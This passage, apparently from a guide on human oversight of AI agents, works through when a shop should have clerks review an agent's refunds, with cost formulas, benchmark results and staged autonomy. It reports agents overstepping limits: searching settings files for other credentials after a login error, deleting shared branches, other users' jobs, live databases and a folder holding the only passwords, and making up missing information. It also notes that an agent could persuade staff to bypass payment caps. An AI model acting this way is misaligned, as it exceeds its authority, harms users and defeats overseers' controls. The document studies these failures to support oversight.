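### When a review is worth its cost

The table leaves the approval threshold open, but a short calculation can supply it. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes through, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches the error, and *c* the cost of the review, including delay. The expected cost of each choice is then:

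without review: p × L

with review: p × L × (1 − d) + c

The second line counts the errors that the reviewer misses, plus the cost of reviewing. It is smaller than the first when

**p × L × d > c**

In words, the shop should ask a person when the loss that a review is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the review.

Suppose 2 per cent of the agent's refunds are wrong, a clerk catches 80 per cent of the errors, and each review takes four minutes, which costs $2 at $30 an hour. Review is then worthwhile for refunds above a threshold of $2 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8) = $125. Reviewing the $180 grinder refund prevents an expected loss of $2.88, which is more than the review costs. With the same catch rate and review cost, a shop that sets its threshold at $200 is implicitly assuming an error rate of 1.25 per cent.

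If the clerk is tired and catches only 30 per cent of errors, the threshold rises to about $333, because each $2 review prevents less loss on average. An unreviewed $300 refund still carries an expected loss of $6 at a 2 per cent error rate, and the shop has to reduce that loss some other way, for example by giving clerks better information or capping payments. Lowering the threshold can also reduce *d*, because clerks who see more requests may pay less attention to each.

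Being able to reverse a step lowers *L*. Suppose the shop pays a $300 refund as frozen credit, and an automatic comparison with warehouse records catches 60 per cent of wrong refunds before the credit unfreezes. A wrong refund then loses the shop an average of $120 (40 per cent of $300), which is just under the threshold. If the shop pays the same refund by bank transfer, *L* is well above the threshold.

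Waiting for an answer adds to *c*. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes the expected wait in the cost of a question, so the cost rises as the person becomes less available. If a request to the clerk waits four hours on average, and each hour costs the shop 50 cents in goodwill, a review costs $4 and the threshold doubles to $250. In this model, the agent should keep looking for the answer itself while it waits, as long as another search costs less than it is expected to save.

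Decision theorists would call this a value-of-information problem, in which someone must decide whether reducing uncertainty before acting is worth the resources. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work from 1956 and 1966.

The simple rule assumes that a reviewer never makes things worse, but a clerk can refuse a valid refund. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) works through a version that allows for bad answers. After a failure, a robot can carry out the repair its own diagnosis suggests, or first ask a person, whose answer is correct 80 per cent of the time, uninformative 15 per cent of the time and wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40 per cent of the time, its expected loss is 7.0 units if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. If they are right 80 per cent of the time, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The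 break-even point is 59 per cent. It rises to 82 per cent if the penalty for asking is small, and if the penalty is large enough the robot should never ask.

### Where the rule fails

The rule depends on the error rate, which a company rarely knows well. A small change in that rate changes the threshold a lot, as these figures for a $2 review show.

| Error rate | Threshold if the clerk catches 80% | Threshold if the clerk catches 30% |
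|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $500 | $1,333 |
| 2% | $125 | $333 |
| 5% | $50 | $133 |

Testing narrows the range of possible error rates slowly. If an agent makes no mistakes in 300 test refunds, its true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, because the usual 95 per cent upper limit after *n* trials without an error is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. The error rate also depends on how people phrase their requests. In Ji and colleagues' experiment, 67.9 per cent of the runs in which an agent acted were safe when the instruction named its target exactly, compared with 8.6 per cent when it said something like "the old one". A shop that tests its agent on precise requests and then uses it on vague ones will set the threshold far too high.

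Rare but very large losses are a second problem. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping a database at a cost of $2 million. The expected loss is $2, and a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors prevents $1.60 of it, so the rule would not require a review. But a small shop might not survive the loss, and nobody can measure a one-in-a-million chance. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents that act on stored memories, adds a second test. The agent may proceed only if the expected loss is low and the probability of a loss above a set size is below a fixed limit. This can block an action that risks a disaster even when its expected loss is low, though someone must still estimate a small probability.

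*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a cruder rule that avoids some of that estimation. The agent asks a person if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one condition is enough, so a tiny error rate can't cancel out a huge loss. Taken literally, though, the rule would require a clerk to approve every email the refund agent sends, since a sent email can't be undone.

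Small losses can add up. If the agent pays 1,000 refunds of $100 a day and gets 2 per cent wrong, the shop loses $2,000 a day, even though every refund is below the $125 threshold. If the errors are unrelated, the shop should still leave these refunds unreviewed, because reviewing them all would cost $2,000 and save $1,600. The threshold rule fails when errors share a cause, as with the misread policy on worn shoes, because one review can then uncover a mistake that affects many refunds. A customer who has worked out the threshold can also avoid review by splitting a $900 claim into nine claims of $100. The shop therefore also needs limits on totals, such as how much one customer can receive in a month without a clerk's approval.

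### Backing written rules with technical limits

An agent instructed to ask before issuing a refund over $125 will usually comply, but the instruction is only part of the model's input and can't enforce the limit. If the payment system rejects refunds over that amount that a clerk hasn't approved, the limit holds even when the model misinterprets its instructions or an attacker inserts new ones.

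The obvious place to start is with credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let software into a system. The refund agent's key should let it refund existing orders and nothing else, so that it can't reach payroll even if it goes badly wrong. Security engineers call this *least privilege*. Bolling (2026), in *When the machine should stop and call a human*, reports that OWASP, a body that tracks software security risks, recently moved "excessive agency" from sixth to third on its list of risks in AI applications. An agent has excessive agency when it has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires.

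A narrow key doesn't help much if the agent can find a broader one. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching settings files for other keys, which might have been meant for a different task. The shop therefore has to control what the agent can read as well as which key it receives.

Spending caps also help when the shop lacks some of the numbers the cost rule needs. With a cap of $500 per refund and $80,000 a day, the shop knows the most the agent can pay out in a day, even if it doesn't know how likely that is. A separate test system likewise limits the damage an experiment can do. An agent testing a new returns policy should work on a copy of the order database and have no key to the live one, because agents have deleted live company databases during what was supposed to be test work.

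Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent could get around such limits by emailing a person and persuading them to take an action it can't take itself. The refund agent might be unable to pay $900 but could still tell the accounts team that a $900 refund is due. If the team pays it, assuming that a clerk has already checked, the cap has failed. Technical limits also allow a wrong $100 refund as readily as a correct one, so they reduce the damage from errors but not the number of errors.

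### When a vague request leads too far

Two more of Anthropic's examples show how an agent can exceed its instructions while trying to help. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work in a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user wrote "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs running on a shared group of computers and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

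In both cases, one question would have settled the matter. Anthropic's automated reviewer treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to tidy up doesn't authorise a mass deletion. The same principle would help a shop manager who writes "clear the old complaints" without expecting the agent to refund them all.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens, with 500 harmless requests and about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything in the folder.

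Qu and colleagues tested Claude Code on paired scenarios that differed only in whether the request spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch. The agent never overreached when the request included these limits, but it overreached in 17.1 per cent of scenarios when they were removed. The easiest precaution is therefore to say what is off limits, though few people will remember to do so every time.

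Sonnet 4.6's rate of overreach also depended on which agent product it ran in, ranging from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent of runs. The lowest rate was in OpenHands, which by default asks the user before continuing. A follow-up study, *SNARE* (2026), found overreach in 19.51 per cent of harmless tasks across 20 combinations of agent and model. It generated scenarios designed to provoke overreach, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

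### Whether agents ask when they should

If agents reliably stopped to ask, companies might need fewer rules. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether agents do this by removing information from complete tasks and recording whether the agent noticed.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, half database questions and half software work. Each task has three to five gaps in the information it provides. For example, one asks for a count of "quick pit stops" in motor racing without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated person questions, but it gets a useful answer only if the question concerns a real gap. The table shows how many tasks each model solved at least once in three attempts.

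| Model | Database, all information given | Database, agent must ask | Software, all information given | Software, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The models could do most of the work once they had the facts. The scoring is harsh, however, because an agent that misses one of five gaps fails the same as one that never asks. A gentler measure is the share of gaps the agents asked about, which was 14 to 61 per cent on the database tasks and 24 to 36 per cent on software.

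Many gaps also became apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 per cent of the gaps when it had access to the database, but only 11 per cent when it did not. A company that allows questions only at the start of a job will miss most of the useful ones.

The 516 tasks in *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) are closer to the work of a refund desk. They take place in simulated versions of everyday apps such as Amazon and Spotify. A user might ask to return "the shirt I bought last week" after buying several, want a larger size that is out of stock, or need to approve a purchase because the price has gone up. The best agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8 per cent, but 78.1 per cent when the researchers gave it the user's answers in advance, so asking the user accounted for much of the difficulty. Some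 agents noticed that information was missing and made it up.

Ji and colleagues tested what makes an agent ask the user a question. They used 2,208 prompts that varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared system. The agents ran these prompts with approvals switched off. They asked more often as the target became vaguer, presumably because they could see several candidates and ask which one the user meant. Higher stakes made almost no difference. The agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when mistakes would stay contained and 64.0 per cent when they could spread and be impossible to undo.

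Depending on the agent, 27 to 46 per cent of all runs crossed at least one boundary, as did 56 to 68 per cent of the runs in which the agent acted. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked the user in 44.5 per cent of its runs in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 per cent of its runs in another product, OpenCode. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's own software but only 10.5 per cent in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that a built-in tool for asking the user explains the difference, so a buyer should check whether a product has one.

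Agents are also bad at asking about rules that nobody has mentioned. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four kinds of agent software on seven versions of each of 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. One version of each task was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or a constraint was vague or missing. Agents completed 13.8 per cent of the tasks when the goal was missing and 77.5 per cent when a constraint was missing, which was about the same as with full information. But only 4.7 per cent of the runs with a missing constraint respected it, and no run both respected the constraint and completed the task.

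Agents unsurprisingly broke a rule they hadn't seen, but it is worrying that they so seldom asked whether there was one. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to every question the agents asked would have raised the share of runs that finished the task within the rules from zero to just 3.2 per cent.

This suggests that the shop's agent is fairly likely to ask which of two grinder orders a customer means, but unlikely to ask whether it may refund clearance items. It may refund them without asking, and the finished job will look fine. The shop has to give the agent the rule on clearance refunds and, where possible, build it into the payment system.

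Training can help agents ask better questions and judge when to ask them. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model to ask better questions, and the gains carried over between database and software tasks. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that, after training, an agent asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask on 83.95 per cent of all instructions, vague and complete. That is good progress, but at the same rate a refund agent would misjudge whether to ask in about 160 of every 1,000 cases. Some of those errors would be needless questions. Shavit and colleagues warn that frequent requests make an agent tiresome to use and can raise privacy problems, and Chen and colleagues found that agents that asked more didn't necessarily do better.

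None of these experiments covers the strongest models on sale in December 2026, and nearly all the people who answered the agents' questions were simulated. The exact rates will soon be out of date. Agents' weakness with unstated rules may last longer, because when a rule is missing, the agent sees no choice to ask about.

### Why no list is complete

In 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government safety institutes and academics, reached a consensus in Singapore that included ten principles for managing agents. The human oversight principle calls for structured human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. The options are approving actions in advance, watching the agent as it works, reviewing actions in batches, and using AI to help with oversight. A company can start with stricter approval requirements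 and relax them as the agent proves reliable.

This fits the per-action approach, but a company should relax approval only for the kinds of action on which the agent has a good record. A thousand correct $50 refunds are little evidence of how the agent will handle a $900 dispute.

The obvious objection to defined points is that nobody can list every consequential action in advance. When a user turns on auto mode, Anthropic's software uses a list to find and remove existing permissions that would let the agent run almost any command, but Anthropic admits that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". General-purpose tools are a large part of the problem. The refund agent can use the same email tool to send a receipt, admit legal fault or agree to a supplier's terms. Context also matters, since deleting an old settings file is routine unless it holds the only copy of the passwords.

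A company can instead list what the agent may do alone and send everything else to a person. If the company forgets to list an action, the result is an unnecessary question rather than an unsupervised action. If 3 per cent of the shop's 1,000 daily cases fall outside the list, a clerk gets 30 extra questions a day, or about two hours of work at four minutes each. Singapore's IMDA also counts unusual behaviour as a trigger for human approval, alongside high stakes, irreversibility and limits that users set themselves. This trigger can catch some actions that nobody thought to list, if the system can recognise them as unusual.

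Listing the permitted actions doesn't help if one of them is "send email", because the agent can write anything in an email. The shop can replace that tool with one that fills in approved templates for receipts, delivery dates and refund confirmations, and have a clerk read any other email the agent drafts before it is sent.

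## Calculating how much review is enough

The shop can decide which refunds a clerk should review by comparing the possible loss from each one with the cost of a review. But it has to treat the agent and the clerks as one system to work out how many of the day's cases will end correctly, or how many clerks it needs to reach a standard it has promised its customers.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for calculating how much review an agent needs. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, and most of the team work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models. A company first picks a target, such as 90 per cent of cases handled correctly, then looks for the cheapest division of work between the agent and people that reaches it. If an agent is right 80 per cent of the time, its fitness for use depends on whether the company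 can find the 20 per cent it gets wrong.

### Reliability with the reviewers included

In the simplest arrangement, the agent finishes every case and gives a confidence score. The company accepts the high-scoring cases and sends the rest to a person. The share of all cases that end correctly is then

**R = c × a + (1 − c) × h**

Here *c* is the share of cases that the company accepts without review, *a* is the accuracy on those cases, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly (Chatrath and colleagues write this last share as *a* with a subscript *h*).

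Suppose the shop gives its agent 1,000 disputed claims, which are harder than ordinary refunds, and the agent decides 800 of them correctly. Clerks decide correctly on 95 per cent of the claims they review. The shop accepts the agent's decisions on the 700 claims with the highest confidence scores, of which 630 are right, and sends the other 300 claims to clerks. Reliability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 91.5 per cent.

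| How the shop picks claims for review | Claims reviewed | Right without review | Right after review | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 800 of 1,000 | – | 80% |
| Lowest confidence scores | 300 | 630 of 700 | 285 of 300 | 91.5% |
| At random | 300 | 560 of 700 | 285 of 300 | 84.5% |
| At random, until it matches the confidence scores | 767 | 186 of 233 | 729 of 767 | 91.5% |

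The 300 low-confidence claims contain 130 of the agent's 200 errors, whereas 300 random claims would contain about 60. If a review costs $2, the shop pays $600 to reach 91.5 per cent accuracy by reviewing the low-confidence claims, and about $1,530 by reviewing claims at random.

The table slightly understates how well random choice performs, because it uses the same *h* throughout. Chatrath and colleagues point out that *h* can change with the selection rule, since low-confidence cases tend to be harder. If the clerks never change a correct decision to a wrong one, they must catch 115 of the 130 errors in the low-confidence pile, or 88 per cent, to get 285 claims right. With the same catch rate on random claims, *h* would be nearly 98 per cent. The shop could then match the accuracy it gets with confidence scores by reviewing 65 per cent of claims at random instead of 77, so using the scores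 would still save more than half the work.

When the accepted cases are less accurate than the reviewed ones, as here, more review can't raise reliability above *h*, the accuracy of the reviewed cases. A shop that wants 97 per cent reliability when its clerks reach 95 per cent accuracy has to improve the reviews or the agent.

In *selective prediction*, a model declines to answer when its confidence is low. Researchers trace the best rule for doing this to C. K. Chow's decades-old work on pattern recognition. In *learning to defer*, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel developed in 2018, a model learns when to answer and when to pass the case to another decision-maker. Even if the model passes on the right cases, the system can perform badly because the people who receive them may get them wrong. Chatrath and colleagues therefore include the result of the review in their measure.

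### Two agents with the same accuracy

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on clinical audits, in which an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question about their care. One question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to find the right blood tests and apply the clinical standard. It then answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "can't tell", and gives its confidence as a percentage. Sixteen systems each audited the same 750 cases.

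The researchers randomly split the cases in half. On one half, they chose the confidence threshold that needed the least review to reach the target plus a margin of five percentage points. They then applied that threshold, unchanged, to the other half. A system passed only if the lower end of its 95 per cent confidence interval was above the target.

A threshold that looks best on one set of cases often does so by luck, which is why the separate halves and the margin matter. Across all the targets Chatrath and colleagues tried, 95 per cent of the chosen policies passed on the new cases with the margin, compared with 46 per cent without it.

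Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed quite different amounts of review.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| How often a right answer has a higher confidence score than a wrong one | 60% | 68% |
| Review needed to pass a 76% target | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of the cases accepted without review | 78% | 84% |

GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human work because its confidence scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was practically unrelated to how well the confidence scores did this, so a buyer can't infer one from the other.

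The amount of review an agent needs also depends on how finely it grades its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different scores, which left so few possible thresholds that it could pass only if a person reviewed every case. Coarse scores also make comparisons at a single target noisy. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax M3 and ranked its answers better, but it needed nearly twice as much review because its nearest workable threshold overshot the target by 11 points.

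A system can also fail even if its estimated reliability is above the target. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, at 10.9 per cent, and its estimate was just above the target, at 76.2 per cent. It failed because the lower end of the estimate's range, 72.5 per cent, was below the target.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90 per cent of the cases passed to them right, but nobody reviewed those cases to test this. The assumption capped every system's reliability at 90 per cent. To reach a target of 85 per cent, every system had to send more than 90 per cent of its cases to a person. Across all systems and targets, an average of 53 per cent of cases needed review under this assumption. The average rose to 76 per cent if reviewers were right 80 per cent of the time, and fell to 39 per cent if they were always right. The amount of review needed therefore depends as much on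 the quality of human review as on the quality of the agent, and experiments with real reviewers give little reason to assume that they are right 90 per cent of the time.

A deployer can check the assumption about reviewer accuracy. GPT-5.4's policy would still pass if reviewers got at least 80.5 per cent of their cases right, and Sonnet 5's would if they got at least 67.7 per cent right. A hospital could measure its own reviewers' accuracy on a batch of difficult cases and compare the result with these thresholds.

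The amount of review also depends on what counts as success. About 22 per cent of the runs had a serious fault in how the agent investigated, including some that reached the right verdict. When Chatrath and colleagues counted these runs as failures, average review rose from 53 to 70 per cent. The refund agent that pays the right amount without confirming the return would also fail under this stricter definition.

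They also tested a cruder policy that sent every "can't tell" verdict to a person, whatever the confidence score. It needed slightly less review on average, 49 per cent against 53, because those verdicts were right only about half the time. They had expected it to waste reviewers' time. A shop could get much of the benefit by sending a clerk every claim that the agent can't decide.

These results all come from one kind of work, and a 76 per cent target is far below what most companies would accept for payments. The percentages won't apply to a refund desk, but the shop can repeat the procedure on its own cases.

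The formula also counts every failure equally. At 91.5 per cent reliability, the shop still gets 85 of every 1,000 claims wrong, and its losses depend on whether each error costs $20 or $2,000. Chatrath and colleagues let a company add a limit on the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1 per cent. But only about four of 375 test cases fall in the worst 1 per cent, which is too few to estimate that loss well.

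### Why average accuracy misleads

An accuracy figure can refer to one step or to a whole job. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one error spoils the job, then a job of *t* steps succeeds with probability *p* to the power *t*. At 99 per cent per step, the refund agent's five steps all succeed about 95 per cent of the time. A job with 50 steps, such as reconciling a month of supplier invoices, succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. At 69 steps, the chance of success drops just below half.

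By the same formula, raising single-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases the success rate of the 50-step job from 60 to 95 per cent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) shows that once single-step accuracy is high, a slight gain lets a model finish much longer tasks.

Real agents don't follow the formula closely, and it can err in either direction. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of four lengths. Average success fell from 76.3 per cent on short tasks to 50.5 per cent on long ones and 52.1 per cent on very long ones. The long tasks were about four times as long as the short ones, so the formula, which assumes independent errors, would have predicted an average of only about 34 per cent on them. But one model, Qwen3 30B, did worse than the formula would predict. It completed 75.8 per cent of short tasks and 22 per cent of long ones, compared with a predicted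 33 per cent, probably because an agent that makes a wrong tool call or forms a wrong hypothesis tends to stick with it.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, therefore treats independent errors as a useful baseline rather than an established law. It concludes that long jobs tend to go either fine or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. If so, 60 per cent success on the invoices means that many months go fine and others go badly wrong, which a manager looking at the average wouldn't expect.

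Evidence from failed runs suggests checking a long job early, before the agent has built much on a mistake, as well as at the end. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that the original error typically came 18 per cent of the way through. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, but in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. Claude did the labelling rather than a person, and the study covered only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice an error and recover.

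Dividing the work into small steps can help too. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a million-step task without a mistake by splitting it into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors along the way. The researchers took the steps as given, but a refund dispute rarely comes already divided into steps.

Even on short tasks, an average doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same cases each time. Suppose two agents each average 80 per cent on 1,000 claims. One always gets the same 800 right, while the other has an 80 per cent chance on every claim. The shop can learn which claims the first agent gets wrong, such as those with two orders for the same item, and give them to a clerk. The shop can't use the type of claim to choose which of the second agent's decisions to review, because all of them are equally likely to be wrong.

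*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) measured this kind of difference. The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two sets: 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose a lot over the period, but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run under the same conditions, and many were sensitive to harmless rewording of the instructions.

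They found that newer models are better *calibrated*, meaning that when they give 80 per cent confidence, they are right about 80 per cent of the time. But an agent that gives 80 per cent for every claim and gets 80 per cent right is perfectly calibrated, and its scores are useless for choosing which claims to review. The shop needs *discrimination*, meaning higher scores for right answers than for wrong ones. Discrimination generally improved in customer service but not on the general tasks, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

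The customer-service tasks also included refunds and booking changes. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common type of rule violation in every model, although the latest models broke the rules much less often. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 26 tasks and another AI model judged the violations.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that companies should demand more reliability as they give an agent more autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably can usefully assist a clerk who checks its work, but it could do real damage working alone.

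### How many checked cases are enough

The shop can't observe its agent's true error rate, so it has to estimate it from cases that a person has checked. Finding no errors in those cases is weaker evidence of a low error rate than it seems.

If *n* independent checks find no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, and the limit is the value of *p* at which this chance equals 5 per cent. The limit is higher if the checks find errors.

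| Errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Limit after 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 1.6% |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 2.1% |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | 3.5% |

To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds is wrong, the shop needs to check about 3,000 refunds and find no errors. At four minutes each, the checks would take a clerk 200 hours.

This arithmetic assumes that the clerk notices every error, but a record may be clean because a tired clerk missed some. If the clerk catches only 80 per cent of errors, the limit after 300 clean checks is about 1.25 per cent, and if the clerk catches 30 per cent, it is over 3 per cent.

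The calculation also assumes that the checked cases resemble the ones the agent will handle alone. If only 2 per cent of refunds are above $500, a random sample of 300 contains about six of them, and six correct decisions are consistent with an error rate near 40 per cent on large refunds. The shop should sample large refunds separately and check a larger share of them.

Running the agent five times on each of 60 claims doesn't produce 300 independent checks either, because an agent that gets a claim wrong once will probably get it wrong again. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a statistical guarantee for an automated judge of agents' work became too optimistic when the data included several runs of each case. Chatrath and colleagues group repeated runs by case, and also group cases that share a customer, patient or site.

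The shop can also fool itself by testing many thresholds. If it tries 20 unsafe thresholds, each on its own set of cases and each with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The shop can avoid this by testing its chosen threshold on new cases, as Chatrath and colleagues did, or by using a stricter standard that accounts for the number of attempts.

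Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, apply the stricter standard and ask how many expert checks a company needs before it can release work without review. In their setting, one AI model writes an answer and another scores it. The first model can revise its answer until the score is high enough or it has used all its attempts. Experts then judge a sample of the passing answers. The company considers only the release rules for which it has good evidence that errors stay below its limit, and picks the one that releases the most work.

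They tested this on questions about financial reports, with an error limit of 5 per cent. As expert checks accumulated, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5 to 24.2 per cent, and about 1.2 per cent of the released answers were wrong. The AI stayed the same, and the company could release more only because it had more evidence, so a low share of unreviewed work doesn't necessarily mean the agent is poor. Simpler rules, which released answers that the second model consistently scored highly, either broke the 5 per cent limit or released at most 1.3 per cent of answers.

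The number of checks needed depends heavily on how far the agent's error rate is below the limit. Cho and Sun prove that it grows with the inverse square of this gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as many checks. If 300 checks can show that an agent with a 3 per cent error rate meets a 5 per cent limit, an agent with a 4 per cent rate would need about 1,200. They also prove that no procedure can avoid this growth, even with unlimited runs of the AI, because extra runs show how often answers pass the second model, not whether an expert would accept them. A company with a mediocre agent therefore has to pay for more checks as well as more errors.

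### Reducing review in stages

The shop can collect this evidence before the agent can do any harm. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run IT systems, recommends starting with a replay of past incidents. The agent then investigates live alerts in "shadow mode", where it can read everything but change nothing. After that, it gets a limited live trial on frequent, reversible actions. At the shop, the sequence might look like this.

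| Stage | What the agent does | What the clerks do |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Decides last month's closed claims | Compare its decisions with the known outcomes |
| Shadow mode | Decides today's claims but can't pay | Handle every claim as usual and study the differences |
| Full review | Prepares each refund | Approve or correct every one before payment |
| Sampled review | Pays refunds when its confidence is above the threshold | Decide the remaining claims and check a random sample of those already paid |

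Shadow mode records the agent's decision, its confidence score and a clerk's own answer for each claim, and the shop can use these to choose a threshold. Since the agent finishes before anyone decides whether to review the claim, the shop can try every possible threshold on the same saved decisions. Chatrath and colleagues warn that this doesn't work when a person steps in partway, because the intervention changes what the agent does next. The shop then has to rerun or simulate the job under each policy. The shadow mode data also includes the clerks' mistakes, so when the agent and a clerk disagree, someone should find out who was right.

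A shop with 1,000 refunds a day can collect 300 checks in a morning, but checks from a quiet day in March are little help in predicting how the agent will handle claims in the week after Christmas. The stages should last long enough to include the kinds of claim the agent will later handle on its own.

When the shop reviews only a sample of refunds, the size of the sample determines how quickly it notices a new problem. If a clerk reads 50 random refunds a day and recognises every error, here is the chance that they see at least one example of the problem.

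| Share of refunds affected | Within one day | Within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 40% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 30% |

A shop can't rely on checking a small sample of refunds to catch a very expensive mistake that happens once in 1,000 refunds. To prevent that kind of mistake, it needs to require approval in advance or set a limit in the payment system.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives explicit rules for moving an agent between stages. The rules apply to each skill separately, so the shop's agent might pay refunds for damaged items alone while clerks still approve its warranty decisions. The agent moves up when people correct its work less often than they did three review periods earlier, the correction rate is below a set ceiling, and a named person authorises the change. If the company has an automatic quality score it trusts, enough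 of the agent's work must also pass that check. The agent moves down automatically when corrections rise or its cases become too unfamiliar.

The asymmetry makes sense, since a needless demotion wastes some clerks' time while a late one lets errors through. Taken literally, however, the rule on improvement would hold back an agent that never needed correcting, because its correction rate couldn't fall. Weber and Taneja acknowledge a more serious weakness, that corrections also become rarer when reviewers stop paying attention. They recommend occasionally planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Their company, Pheo, has tested parts of the system on a few dozen prompts with an AI judge, but that trial didn't test the promotion rules.

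A demotion rule has to allow for some chance errors. Suppose the shop returns to full review whenever a clerk finds three or more errors in a day's sample of 50. An agent with a steady 1 per cent error rate would trigger the rule about once every ten weeks. If its error rate jumped to 5 per cent, it would do so on nearly half of all days, so the shop would usually react within two or three days. If one error were enough to trigger the rule, the 1 per cent agent would go back to full review on about two days in five.

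*Soei* (2026) proposes similar levels for coding agents. At the higher levels, people check samples of the work. At the top level, the agent can release software within set rules while people review the audit. An agent earns a level for one class of task and loses it automatically if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade.

### When the shop has to test again

A supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight. The new model may be more accurate on average but worse on the shop's claims, or it may be equally accurate but give less useful confidence scores. The threshold that suited the old model may then let too many errors through. Chatrath and colleagues tie each result to a particular version of the agent, its tools and its cases, and distinguish changes that need only a new calculation from those that need new runs.

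| What changes | Example at the shop | What the shop has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Target, cost or quality of review | New clerks get fewer reviewed claims right | Recalculate from the existing results |
| Definition of success | A refund now counts as correct only if the agent confirmed the return | Re-score the saved runs, or rerun any whose logs lack the information |
| Model, instructions, tools or connected systems | The supplier upgrades the model, or the agent gains a bank-transfer tool | Run the agent again and repeat the test |
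| Kinds of case | The shop starts selling furniture or opens in another country | Run the agent on a sample of the new cases |

If a company changes the threshold after looking at the test results, it also needs to run a new test on unused cases. Chatrath and colleagues leave open how a company should detect gradual changes, such as customers learning to write more persuasive complaints. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends returning an agent to shadow mode when it takes more unsupported actions or the data it receives changes, and keeping it there until replays and limited trials support its autonomy again.

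For the shop, this means asking the supplier for notice of model changes, keeping a set of old claims ready to replay, and keeping enough trained clerks to go back to full review. Reviewing a thousand refunds at four minutes each takes about 67 hours, a day's work for more than eight clerks, so a shop that has kept only two can't withdraw the agent's autonomy.

### Assisted evaluation and autonomy certificates

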